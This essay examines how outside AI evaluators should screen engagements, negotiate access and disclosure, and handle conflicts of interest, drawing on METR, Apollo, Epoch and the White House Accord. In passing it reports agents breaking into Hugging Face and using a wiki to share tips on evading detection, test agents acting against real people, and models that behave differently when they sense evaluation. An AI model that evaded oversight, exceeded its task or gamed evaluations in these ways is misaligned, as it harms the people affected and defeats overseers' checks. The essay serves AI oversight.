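# What Third-Party AI Evaluators Should Refuse, Restrict and Disclose

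## What outside AI evaluators do and to whom they answer

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation or person that tests an AI company's models or reviews its safety practices and claims. The developer is the company that builds the model. An engagement is one agreed piece of work, with its client, scope, access and terms.

Outsiders need evaluators because they can check very little by themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that more openness from developers would not be enough, since many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They say that "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the best, get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of the authors work at organisations that carry out such assessments,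 so they have some interest in seeing more of them, but their point about confidentiality holds anyway.

### Four kinds of work

People use "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "audit" loosely, sometimes for the same job. Distinguishing them is useful because each kind of work supports a different claim.

A capability test measures what a model can do. The evaluator sets tasks, gives the model tools and time, and scores the results. In one well-known case, before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the separate organisation METR. ARC looked for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources without human help. OpenAI described the limits of this testing in its system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its testing. ARC could not fine-tune the model,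 that is, train it further for a particular task. It also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the risk. In general, success on a capability test proves that the model can do the task, but failure may only mean that the testers had the wrong version or too little time.

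Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find out how it fails. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors tried to make chatbots from several developers break their own rules. Red-teaming produces a set of failures. If the attackers find none, the reader learns little without knowing how long they tried and what access they had. The term is also applied loosely, as when OpenAI classified ARC's capability tests as "expert red teaming".

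In a review of a risk report, the evaluator checks the evidence in the developer's written case that its models are safe enough and judges whether the conclusion follows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and METR published a review of it. A reviewer doesn't have to run any tests. The danger is that the developer left something out of its case that the reviewer may have no way to see.

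An audit checks a company against a standard or its own claims and reaches a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues define audits of frontier AI developers as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They say an auditor should examine the whole organisation, including the models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Existing audits are narrower. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over customer data, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. New York City passed a law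 in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites the law as a warning because its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

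Some work fits none of these four categories. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation of the break-in was closer to an accident inquiry than to a test.

### Clients, readers and contract terms

The client is often the developer, but not always. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, with methods for assessing whether humans could lose control of AI systems. Businesses that buy AI also hire evaluators. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, for example, evaluates systems for its clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). An insurer may want an assessment before pricing a policy, an investor may want one before investing, and a party to a lawsuit may hire an evaluator as an expert witness. Some evaluators have no client, and instead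 use a product on the same terms as any other customer and publish what they find. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments still rest on public information and public products. Evaluators who work this way aren't bound by a contract with the developer, but they can't examine anything the developer hasn't made public.

Most of the people who rely on an evaluation did not commission it. They include users, policymakers, investors, insurers and executives choosing an AI vendor. Such an executive needs to know, as Desai puts it, who did the assessment, which safeguards they examined and what they excluded. None of these readers negotiated the evaluator's contract with its client, and few will ever see it. Yet that contract limits what the evaluator can tell them, and so how far it can answer to them.

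Four terms will come up repeatedly.

- **Non-disclosure agreement (NDA):** a contract that forbids a party to reveal what it learns. Evaluators who see unreleased models or internal documents can expect to sign one. The exceptions in it matter more than its existence.
- **Redaction right:** a developer's contractual power to remove specified information from a report before publication.
- **Veto:** a developer's power to stop a report from coming out at all.
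- **Conflict of interest:** a financial, personal or professional tie that could bias an evaluator's judgment. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews safety controls it helped to design.

A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report can work much like a veto if the right is broad enough. A developer that may strike only trade secrets and dangerous technical detail must leave the evaluator's conclusion in place, but one that may strike anything it considers sensitive can remove the conclusion too. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports, but they want the full version to reach the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

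### From the 2023 pilots to the White House Accord

METR now describes itself as a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began with informal work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which many people took for auditing. METR later published a correction saying it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It called the projects informal pilots or research collaborations. All the work was under NDA, and METR had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform decisions about release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

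METR lacked both a right and a duty to report alarming results to outsiders, and these are separate problems. It could not have warned outsiders without the company's consent, and it could have stayed silent without breaking any promise. METR's correction deserves some weight as evidence because it gave up the prestige of being thought an auditor. METR said that it wanted formal arrangements with access commitments but did not yet have them.

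The AI Evaluator Forum did not issue AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, until December 2025. A month later, Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers who grant non-public access still typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They added that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

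In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents had taken over a German programming wiki and used it to share tips on avoiding detection. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. The first step of his plan was for every frontier company to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with near-employee access who would verify safety practices and report incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this immediately and on its own. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial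 control.

On paper, this reverses the 2023 terms on both access and publication, but it is still a promise from the company under examination, which can presumably withdraw it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be regulating itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

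The White House took up part of the idea on 29 September, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
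2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

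Under the fourth layer, the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board, which partly answers the question of whom the auditor serves. This is better than reporting to the managers who built the controls, but it is not the same as reporting to the public. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. This seems generous, because a company could satisfy the third layer, as Mascellino describes it, with an auditor who visits for two weeks and publishes nothing.

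Desai also complains that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same pledge with assessments of very different rigour. Desai is right about these gaps, but runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, all six signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. SpaceX is now listed as a signatory in place of xAI. The order of the deadlines is odd, since an auditor could start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing,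 and the pledges remain voluntary.

### Who does the work, and who picks them

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and is one of the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with. Other specialist groups, such as Apollo Research, also test frontier models, as does the UK government's AI Security Institute. Contractors and assessment firms like Booz Allen and Schellman come from the older fields of consulting and security certification.

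None of these groups has everyone's confidence. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, has a different objection: many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes vulnerable software. The two complaints are hard to address together, because the people with the least connection to the developers also tend to have the least experience with their unreleased systems.

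Developers still mostly choose their evaluators. Under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and a White House official told Curi that the companies should agree among themselves on what they want. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists alternative proposals for licensed private certifiers, a single independent testing body and a government office that approves models before release. It warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. They would also set up an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

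### Three decisions for the evaluator

As long as those institutions are missing, a good deal rests on what the evaluator itself will agree to.

An outside evaluator can refuse all or part of an engagement, but the 2023 pilots show why this is hard. Although the terms were poor, the pilots let METR develop its methods on models that few outsiders could reach. However, people mistook the pilots for oversight, and METR had to correct them afterwards. An evaluator offered the same terms today could decline, or could accept and say from the first day that the work is research.

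An outside evaluator can restrict its testing and what it releases. It can limit which systems its testers may attack, when they must stop, and who may hold a working method for defeating a model's safeguards. Withholding such a method to prevent harm is quite different from a developer cutting a paragraph to avoid embarrassment, but a reader who sees only the redacted report may be unable to tell which has happened.

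An evaluator must also decide what to disclose, to whom and when. It usually tells the developer first, but it may also need to tell a regulator, the people at risk and the public. Readers also need to know the terms on which the evaluator worked. Desai imagines an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a frontier model while the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope. By then, the evaluator has few options beyond those it secured in the contract, which is why the decision to refuse comes first.

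## Work an evaluator should refuse

The easiest time to turn down work is before anyone signs a contract, when the evaluator has usually seen nothing confidential and can decline without accusing the client of anything. A workable rule is to refuse an engagement if an honest account of the results could not support the client's intended use, or if the test could do more harm than its results could prevent. Changing the scope, wording or staff will fix most requests that initially break this rule.

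### Screening a request

The evaluator should first get the client to write down, in one sentence, what it wants to be able to say afterwards. OpenAI's *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations* makes a similar point about reports, which it considers most useful when they specify the claim that the test was set up to support. With that sentence in hand, the evaluator can ask five questions:

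1. Will anyone present the result as more than it is?
2. Can this access, in this much time, support the claim?
3. Does the evaluator know this risk well enough to notice a wrong answer?
4. Would it be judging something it built, designed or advised on?
5. Could the test do more harm than the result could prevent?

Misrepresentation is the first reason to refuse work, because most readers can't check an evaluation and rely on the evaluator's name. An evaluation that the developer misdescribes leaves them worse off than no outside evaluation, since without one they at least know that no outsider has checked. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This helps, although many more people will see the launch announcement than the report.

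*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to fine-tune it, and white-box access gives full access to the internals. The paper suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and white-box access for a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the result. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the release depends on its work, because if it does, black-box access is too limited.

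Time matters as much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They add that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they don't have time to design new tests or re-run failed ones.

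A clean result from a short test also proves less than it seems to. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 300 independent runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean runs can't comfortably rule out a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day for a model used a million times a day. Even this calculation holds only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from real use, could appear harmless in evaluations and behave differently once deployed.

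Apollo Research has met this problem twice this year and handled it differently each time. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo could not produce meaningful results on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's evaluation awareness was too high. In October, Apollo reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but added that the model talked about being tested much more often, which lowered Apollo's confidence in the finding. Both responses seem right, since Apollo had a result to qualify only for Argon. But the critic's complaint that the Opus 4.6 failure appeared as a procedural footnote is fair. An evaluator that abandons an evaluation should disclose that as prominently as it would have announced a finding.

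Expertise is easier to judge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends that cybersecurity specialists assess cyber risks and biologists assess biological ones, and that they have enough statistical skill to handle noisy results. A tester without domain knowledge may conclude that a model is safe when the test was badly built. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also distinguishes between generating facts, for example by running capability tests, and analysing evidence that others have produced. Buck suspects that these require very different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. A good red team may therefore be the wrong choice to review a risk report.

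Evaluators slip more gradually into judging their own work. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessors who help a developer design specialised tests, and others who confirm that a developer's tests were sound. A firm that designs tests in spring and is asked to confirm them in autumn will find it hard to report that they were bad. This could now happen to Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. It is one of four outside assessors that OpenAI signed in November 2026, and OpenAI's researchers are to use its findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. Such work is fine, but Goodfire should not take part in judging later whether the improvements succeeded.

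The last question is whether the evaluator can run the test safely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one test took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute resumed most evaluation activity about two months after reporting the incident. By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. The tests had been worth running before the pause, but AISI needed these changes to run them safely enough.

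### What Apollo's written refusals leave open

Apollo Research mainly studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It has put some of its refusals in writing. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the outcome and work that would result in a misrepresentation of Apollo's research or results. It also states that Apollo does not and never will "actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior". Publishing such rules saves argument later because clients know what not to ask for.

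The rule on misrepresentation doesn't specify whose misrepresentation counts. A developer may describe Apollo's work accurately in its system card while its chief executive overstates it in an interview. Readers may also misunderstand the work on their own, as many did with METR's 2023 pilots. Nor does the rule specify how confident Apollo must be, before the work starts, that misrepresentation will follow, or whether an omission counts. For example, Google DeepMind could have accurately quoted the finding that Argon misbehaved less while leaving out the caveat about evaluation awareness. An evaluator could address such omissions by declining any client that won't agree to include the main limitation wherever it cites the main finding.

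The rule on training is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how capable a model must be before training it to scheme is forbidden. In 2024, before the rule existed, Apollo Research listed "scheming model organisms" among its evaluation team's current projects. A model organism here is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. Such work need not break the rule, because a small model that schemes in a toy setting is probably not dangerous to anyone.

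It is also unclear whether "behavior" in Apollo's rule includes capability. Charnock and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on custom data helps bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting misses, and so gives a more reliable upper bound on what the model could do. An evaluator that never does this may understate the danger. "Actively" is unclear too, since it might allow Apollo to test a dangerous model that somebody else had trained. SecureBio partly avoids the problem by asking developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, which show what the model can already do without anyone making it more dangerous. A more precise rule would list the capabilities that an evaluator will not train for, and specify who keeps the trained model afterwards and when they must delete it.

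In its norms, Apollo also says that it runs an experiment only if the benefits "clearly outweigh the harms", but it doesn't say who decides. The researchers who designed the experiment are poorly suited to make that judgment, and a colleague with no stake in the paper would be a better choice.

### Refusals that a new scope would cure

Most of these grounds are objections to the current terms of an offer, so an evaluator that refuses on one of them should tell the client what changes would make the work acceptable.

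| Ground | What would cure it | When to refuse anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation | The client accepts the evaluator's wording and its right to correct overstatements in public | The client insists on a claim that the work can't support |
| Access or time | More days, deeper access or a narrower claim | The client wants to keep both the broad claim and the thin access |
| Expertise | A specialist partner, or dropping that part of the work | Nobody qualified is available before the deadline |
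| Earlier work | Another evaluator takes the affected part | The earlier work is the main thing under review |
| Hazard | Better containment, a weaker model or a harmless stand-in task | A failure of containment could be catastrophic, or the client wants the dangerous product itself |

Evaluators that lack expertise in an area can work with groups that have it, and this is already common. For example, SecureBio (2026) is developing biological threat evaluations for the European Commission in a consortium led by FAR.AI, another evaluation group, so it doesn't have to cover chemical and nuclear threats by itself. But extra time, money or staff won't solve the problem if a client is determined to mislead.

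### Three requests

*A developer offers five working days with a finished model just before launch, and plans to advertise the test as proof of safety.* The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate. Asking for the other 15 would not be enough, though, because no finite test can prove a model safe. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

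The evaluator should refuse the advertised claim and offer a narrower one that states what it looked for in five days, which tools it used, what it found and what it did not examine. The job is worth taking if the developer agrees to this, since five days may be enough to find something serious. The evaluator should decline if the developer still wants the word "proof", even if the developer offers a month for the work.

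*A rival developer, or a short-seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), commissions an attack on a company's model.* The client's motive alone doesn't justify refusal. A flaw is real regardless of who paid to find it, and developers that choose their own evaluators have motives too. Buck's list of third-party assessments includes the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and classes it as an assessment whose conclusions don't depend on undisclosed facts. The United States is hardly neutral, but readers who can see the evidence depend less on the assessor's neutrality.

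The evaluator should therefore name the client, fix its methods before it sees any results and commit to publishing even if the model passes. A short-seller has a reason to suppress a good result. If it insists on being able to do so, the evaluator should decline the work, because publishing only the failures would misrepresent what it found. The evaluator should also not give the client any working attack. The client can't authorize attacks on a system it doesn't own, so the job may be impossible unless the model's weights are public or its developer allows such testing.

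*A government agency asks how well a model performs offensive tasks, such as breaking into networks.* Governments already commission tests of dangerous capabilities. SecureBio won a contract from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, before its European work. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* lists CAISI testing agreements with five developers but argues that CAISI's evaluations, however rigorous, are not independent of industry influence.

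An agency worried about criminals and an agency that wants to buy a hacking tool would order nearly the same test. Their purpose is easier to tell from what they want delivered. An agency assessing risk needs scores, the test conditions and perhaps a few examples, while a buyer will want the prompts, the software around the model and any fine-tuned version. An evaluator can take the job if it hands over only measurements, locks up or destroys the attack tools, and can contain the model while it works. It will still have to build fairly good attack tools, because a weak attempt would understate what the model can do, but it should refuse to keep improving them once it has its measurement. Building such tools for a government may be lawful and even worthwhile, but it isn't evaluation, and a firm that does it will struggle to present itself later as a neutral judge of the same model.

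### If a laxer evaluator takes the job

The main objection to refusing work is that a worse evaluator will do it instead, leaving the public with a poorer test. This is a serious objection when the concern is limited access or hazard, because a careful evaluator with five days will state its limits and contain the model, and its replacement may do neither. That is a good reason to negotiate before walking away. It doesn't justify accepting misrepresentation, because an evaluator that endorses a false claim to keep out a laxer firm is being just as lax. Apollo's norms commit it, other things being equal, to helping prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, which would result if every evaluator accepted the objection.

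The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out third-party evaluations rigorously and securely. A refusal by one of them therefore leaves a developer that wants a credible evaluator with few alternatives, but it could also mean that nobody tests the model.

Accountants call it opinion shopping when a company looks for an auditor who will give the answer it wants. Suppose an AI system is unsafe, and each of five evaluators would wrongly pass it with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. A dishonest developer that tries them in turn and publishes only a pass can therefore raise the chance of a wrong pass from 20% to 67%, even if all five evaluators are honest.

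Suppose also that each evaluator passes a safe system 90% of the time, and that a reader initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A pass from a single evaluation raises the chance that the system is safe to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If the reader knows that the developer could try up to five evaluators and would show only a pass, the same pass raises the chance to just 60%. Now suppose the developer has to disclose that two evaluators failed the system before the third passed it. That sequence has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for a safe system and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for an unsafe one, so the chance that the system is safe falls to about 7%. Once disclosed, the shopping leaves the developer with a much weaker case for safety than if it had stopped at the first failure and fixed the model.

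Readers learn less from a refusal than from a failure. An evaluator that declines because five days is too short has learned nothing about the model, though its refusal does show that whoever took the job accepted terms another evaluator considered inadequate. A dismissal partway through is more worrying, but companies also dismiss evaluators for being slow or expensive, so readers need each side's account of the reason. United States financial regulation already addresses this problem by requiring listed companies that change auditors to report the change and any recent disagreements with the old auditor.

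Proposals for AI only partly address this problem. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. That would expose disagreement among evaluators who finished the work, but not the names of those who declined it. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests that auditors commit in advance to publishing their results at launch. If every evaluator did so, a developer could not hide a failure by hiring someone else. But the post would allow developers to submit a model as little as a week before release, which leaves time to find only the obvious problems. An evaluator can help by keeping a public list of the requests it declines and why, and by telling clients about the list on the first call, before they share anything confidential.

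The 67% figure holds only if evaluators' errors are independent, and in practice they surely are not. Evaluators use some of the same benchmarks, receive the same version of the model and face the same problem of the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Suppose that in 10% of cases a shared blind spot makes all five pass an unsafe system, and that otherwise their errors are independent, with each evaluator's overall error rate still 20%. The chance of at least one wrong pass falls to about 50%, so shopping gains the developer less. But the chance that all five wrongly pass the system rises from about 0.03% to 10%. Five passes from evaluators with shared blind spots are therefore weak evidence of safety, even if the developer discloses everything.

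Evaluators also differ in strictness, and developers don't choose them at random. If a developer knows that one of the five would pass an unsafe system 60% of the time, it can go there first and have a 60% chance of passing with no earlier failures or refusals to disclose. Only the evaluators' own records, or an outside check on their quality, would reveal that evaluator's leniency. Disclosing an earlier failure can also make a system look less safe than it is, because the developer may have fixed the fault and honestly passed the next test. Any list of earlier results should therefore include the version of the model each evaluator tested.

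### Weak access now, better access later

Some evaluators would also accept poor terms because weak access now may lead to better access later. This argument has some merit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which did not require it to be an auditor. Three years after its informal pilots, METR is working inside frontier companies. Apollo likewise says its current pilot with OpenAI builds on earlier joint research.

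However, the timing suggests that patience was not the main reason for the offers of near-employee access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reports that METR seemed to get no special access after the 2023 pilots. The offers came in September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the public calls to slow down, though the earlier work probably made METR and Apollo the obvious choices.

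OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are a current example of this choice. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the terms the four evaluators accepted fall short of that. Mowshowitz is glad the work is happening and considers all four good picks, but he worries that OpenAI is walking back the pledge, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter had called for the same access that a company's highly privileged employees have. Its signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, included Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff.

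Their organisations had understandable reasons to sign with OpenAI anyway. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and refusing would have meant giving up evidence that hardly any outsider has seen. But four respected organisations have now accepted weaker terms than OpenAI promised, which gives it less reason to improve them. The four might have got better terms by refusing together, but one refusing alone probably would not have, because OpenAI could still have turned to the other three.

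Two features of the pilot make Apollo's decision easier to defend. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as essential. The pilot also lasts only four months, after which Apollo can ask for more or leave. Readers can judge the pilot by the standard Apollo had already set in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which says embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

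But an evaluator has to be able to leave. A commenter on Buck's post says that evaluators must lose either access or integrity, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about Enron because it couldn't afford to lose the client. Buck finds the tension concerning but replies that Redwood mostly doesn't face it, since Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive without access. An evaluator should accept weak access only if the access can support the claim being made, the arrangement has an end date, the evaluator is free to say how weak the access was, and it has enough other work to leave when that date comes.

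## Payment, staff ties and other conflicts of interest

An evaluator that can't afford to lose a client has a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest. It has to decide which findings to stress and how hard to push when the client objects, and those decisions can be biased without anyone noticing. Two rules seem reasonable. Nobody who stands to gain or lose from a result should decide it, and the evaluator should disclose any remaining tie that would make a reasonable reader trust the result less.

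### How a tie can bias a result

The simplest conflict is pay that depends on the findings. Apollo refuses such pay, and the AI Evaluator Forum says in its September letter that no embedded evaluator should accept it. But banning it doesn't remove every financial reason to please a client, because an evaluator on a flat fee still has one if it hopes for more work. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 a year and renews the contract each year with probability 0.9. The expected number of further years is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, worth $4.5 million. If a harsh report lowers the yearly chance of renewal to 0.8, the expected number falls to 4, and the evaluator loses $2.5 million in expected fees, five times its annual fee.

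The same problem arises with access, even if no money changes hands. METR charges developers nothing, but they can decline to invite it back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this. It describes a pilot that assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR says it relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller judgment calls, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

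METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a claim it couldn't defend was ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify, because a regulator or a customer would want to know which company was doing worse.

Equity is a simpler conflict, since an evaluator who owns shares in a developer gains if a good report raises the share price. Former employees can't always sell their shares, because private companies often restrict when they can. A past job can bias an evaluator for or against a developer, since they may go easy on old colleagues or may have left angry. A possible future job matters too, because developers can pay far more than nonprofits, and an evaluator who wants to work for one may soften a report they know it will read.

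Donors can create the same conflict indirectly if they own part of a company that their grantee evaluates. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a supposedly independent UN panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed companies the panel has assessed.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

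In January 2025 an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch was setting aside for its own tests. OpenAI had promised not to train on them, but only verbally.

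When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and the two tests used different sets of problems and possibly different amounts of computing power, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But readers of the December announcement had no way to know that OpenAI had paid for the exam and held most of the answers.

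The funding was defensible, since somebody has to pay mathematicians to write hard problems. But Epoch could have told its contributors and readers about it, and could have held back more of the problems from the start. An evaluator should refuse any contract that forbids it to name its funder, because readers can't allow for a conflict they don't know about.

### METR's donations and Apollo's fees

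METR accepts no money from AI companies. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with a small part of its income coming from its European AI Office contract, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, which means free use of their models. (A token is the small chunk of text by which developers measure and bill that use.)

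Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay fair market value for its work. Beyond that payment, it accepts no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer.

METR's policy means no developer can punish it by withholding a fee. METR also says independent funding has been crucial to its freedom to choose the most promising research. But donations may not fund enough evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the amount needed.

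Donors may also have stakes in the companies being evaluated. METR's funders include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. METR's stated ban covers donors who work for a frontier company but doesn't mention donors who own part of one. This conflict is weaker than one created by a direct payment from Anthropic, because METR has many donors and none of them needs to see a report before it comes out, but readers of METR's reports on Anthropic would still want to know about it.

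Apollo's policy makes the companies that create the risk pay for checking it, and this funding can grow with demand in a way that charity probably can't. Apollo compares the approach to practice in larger, well-established industries and presents it as suitable until other mechanisms become promising. But a fair price is hard to establish with so few buyers, and an evaluator with few clients may depend heavily on each one.

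The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and generally requires the firm to give up the audit if this lasts five years. An AI evaluator whose fees came in equal shares from the six original signatories of the White House accord would get about 17% from each, which is above the 15% threshold.

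METR's free tokens are harder to classify. The tokens it uses to evaluate a model aren't a gift, just as the records a company shows its accountant aren't. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, which saves it money. Apollo's rule against miscellaneous grants would arguably exclude those tokens. They might also conflict with Anthropic's own criteria, because *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR could settle most of this by publishing the list price of the tokens it receives and paying for any it uses outside evaluations.

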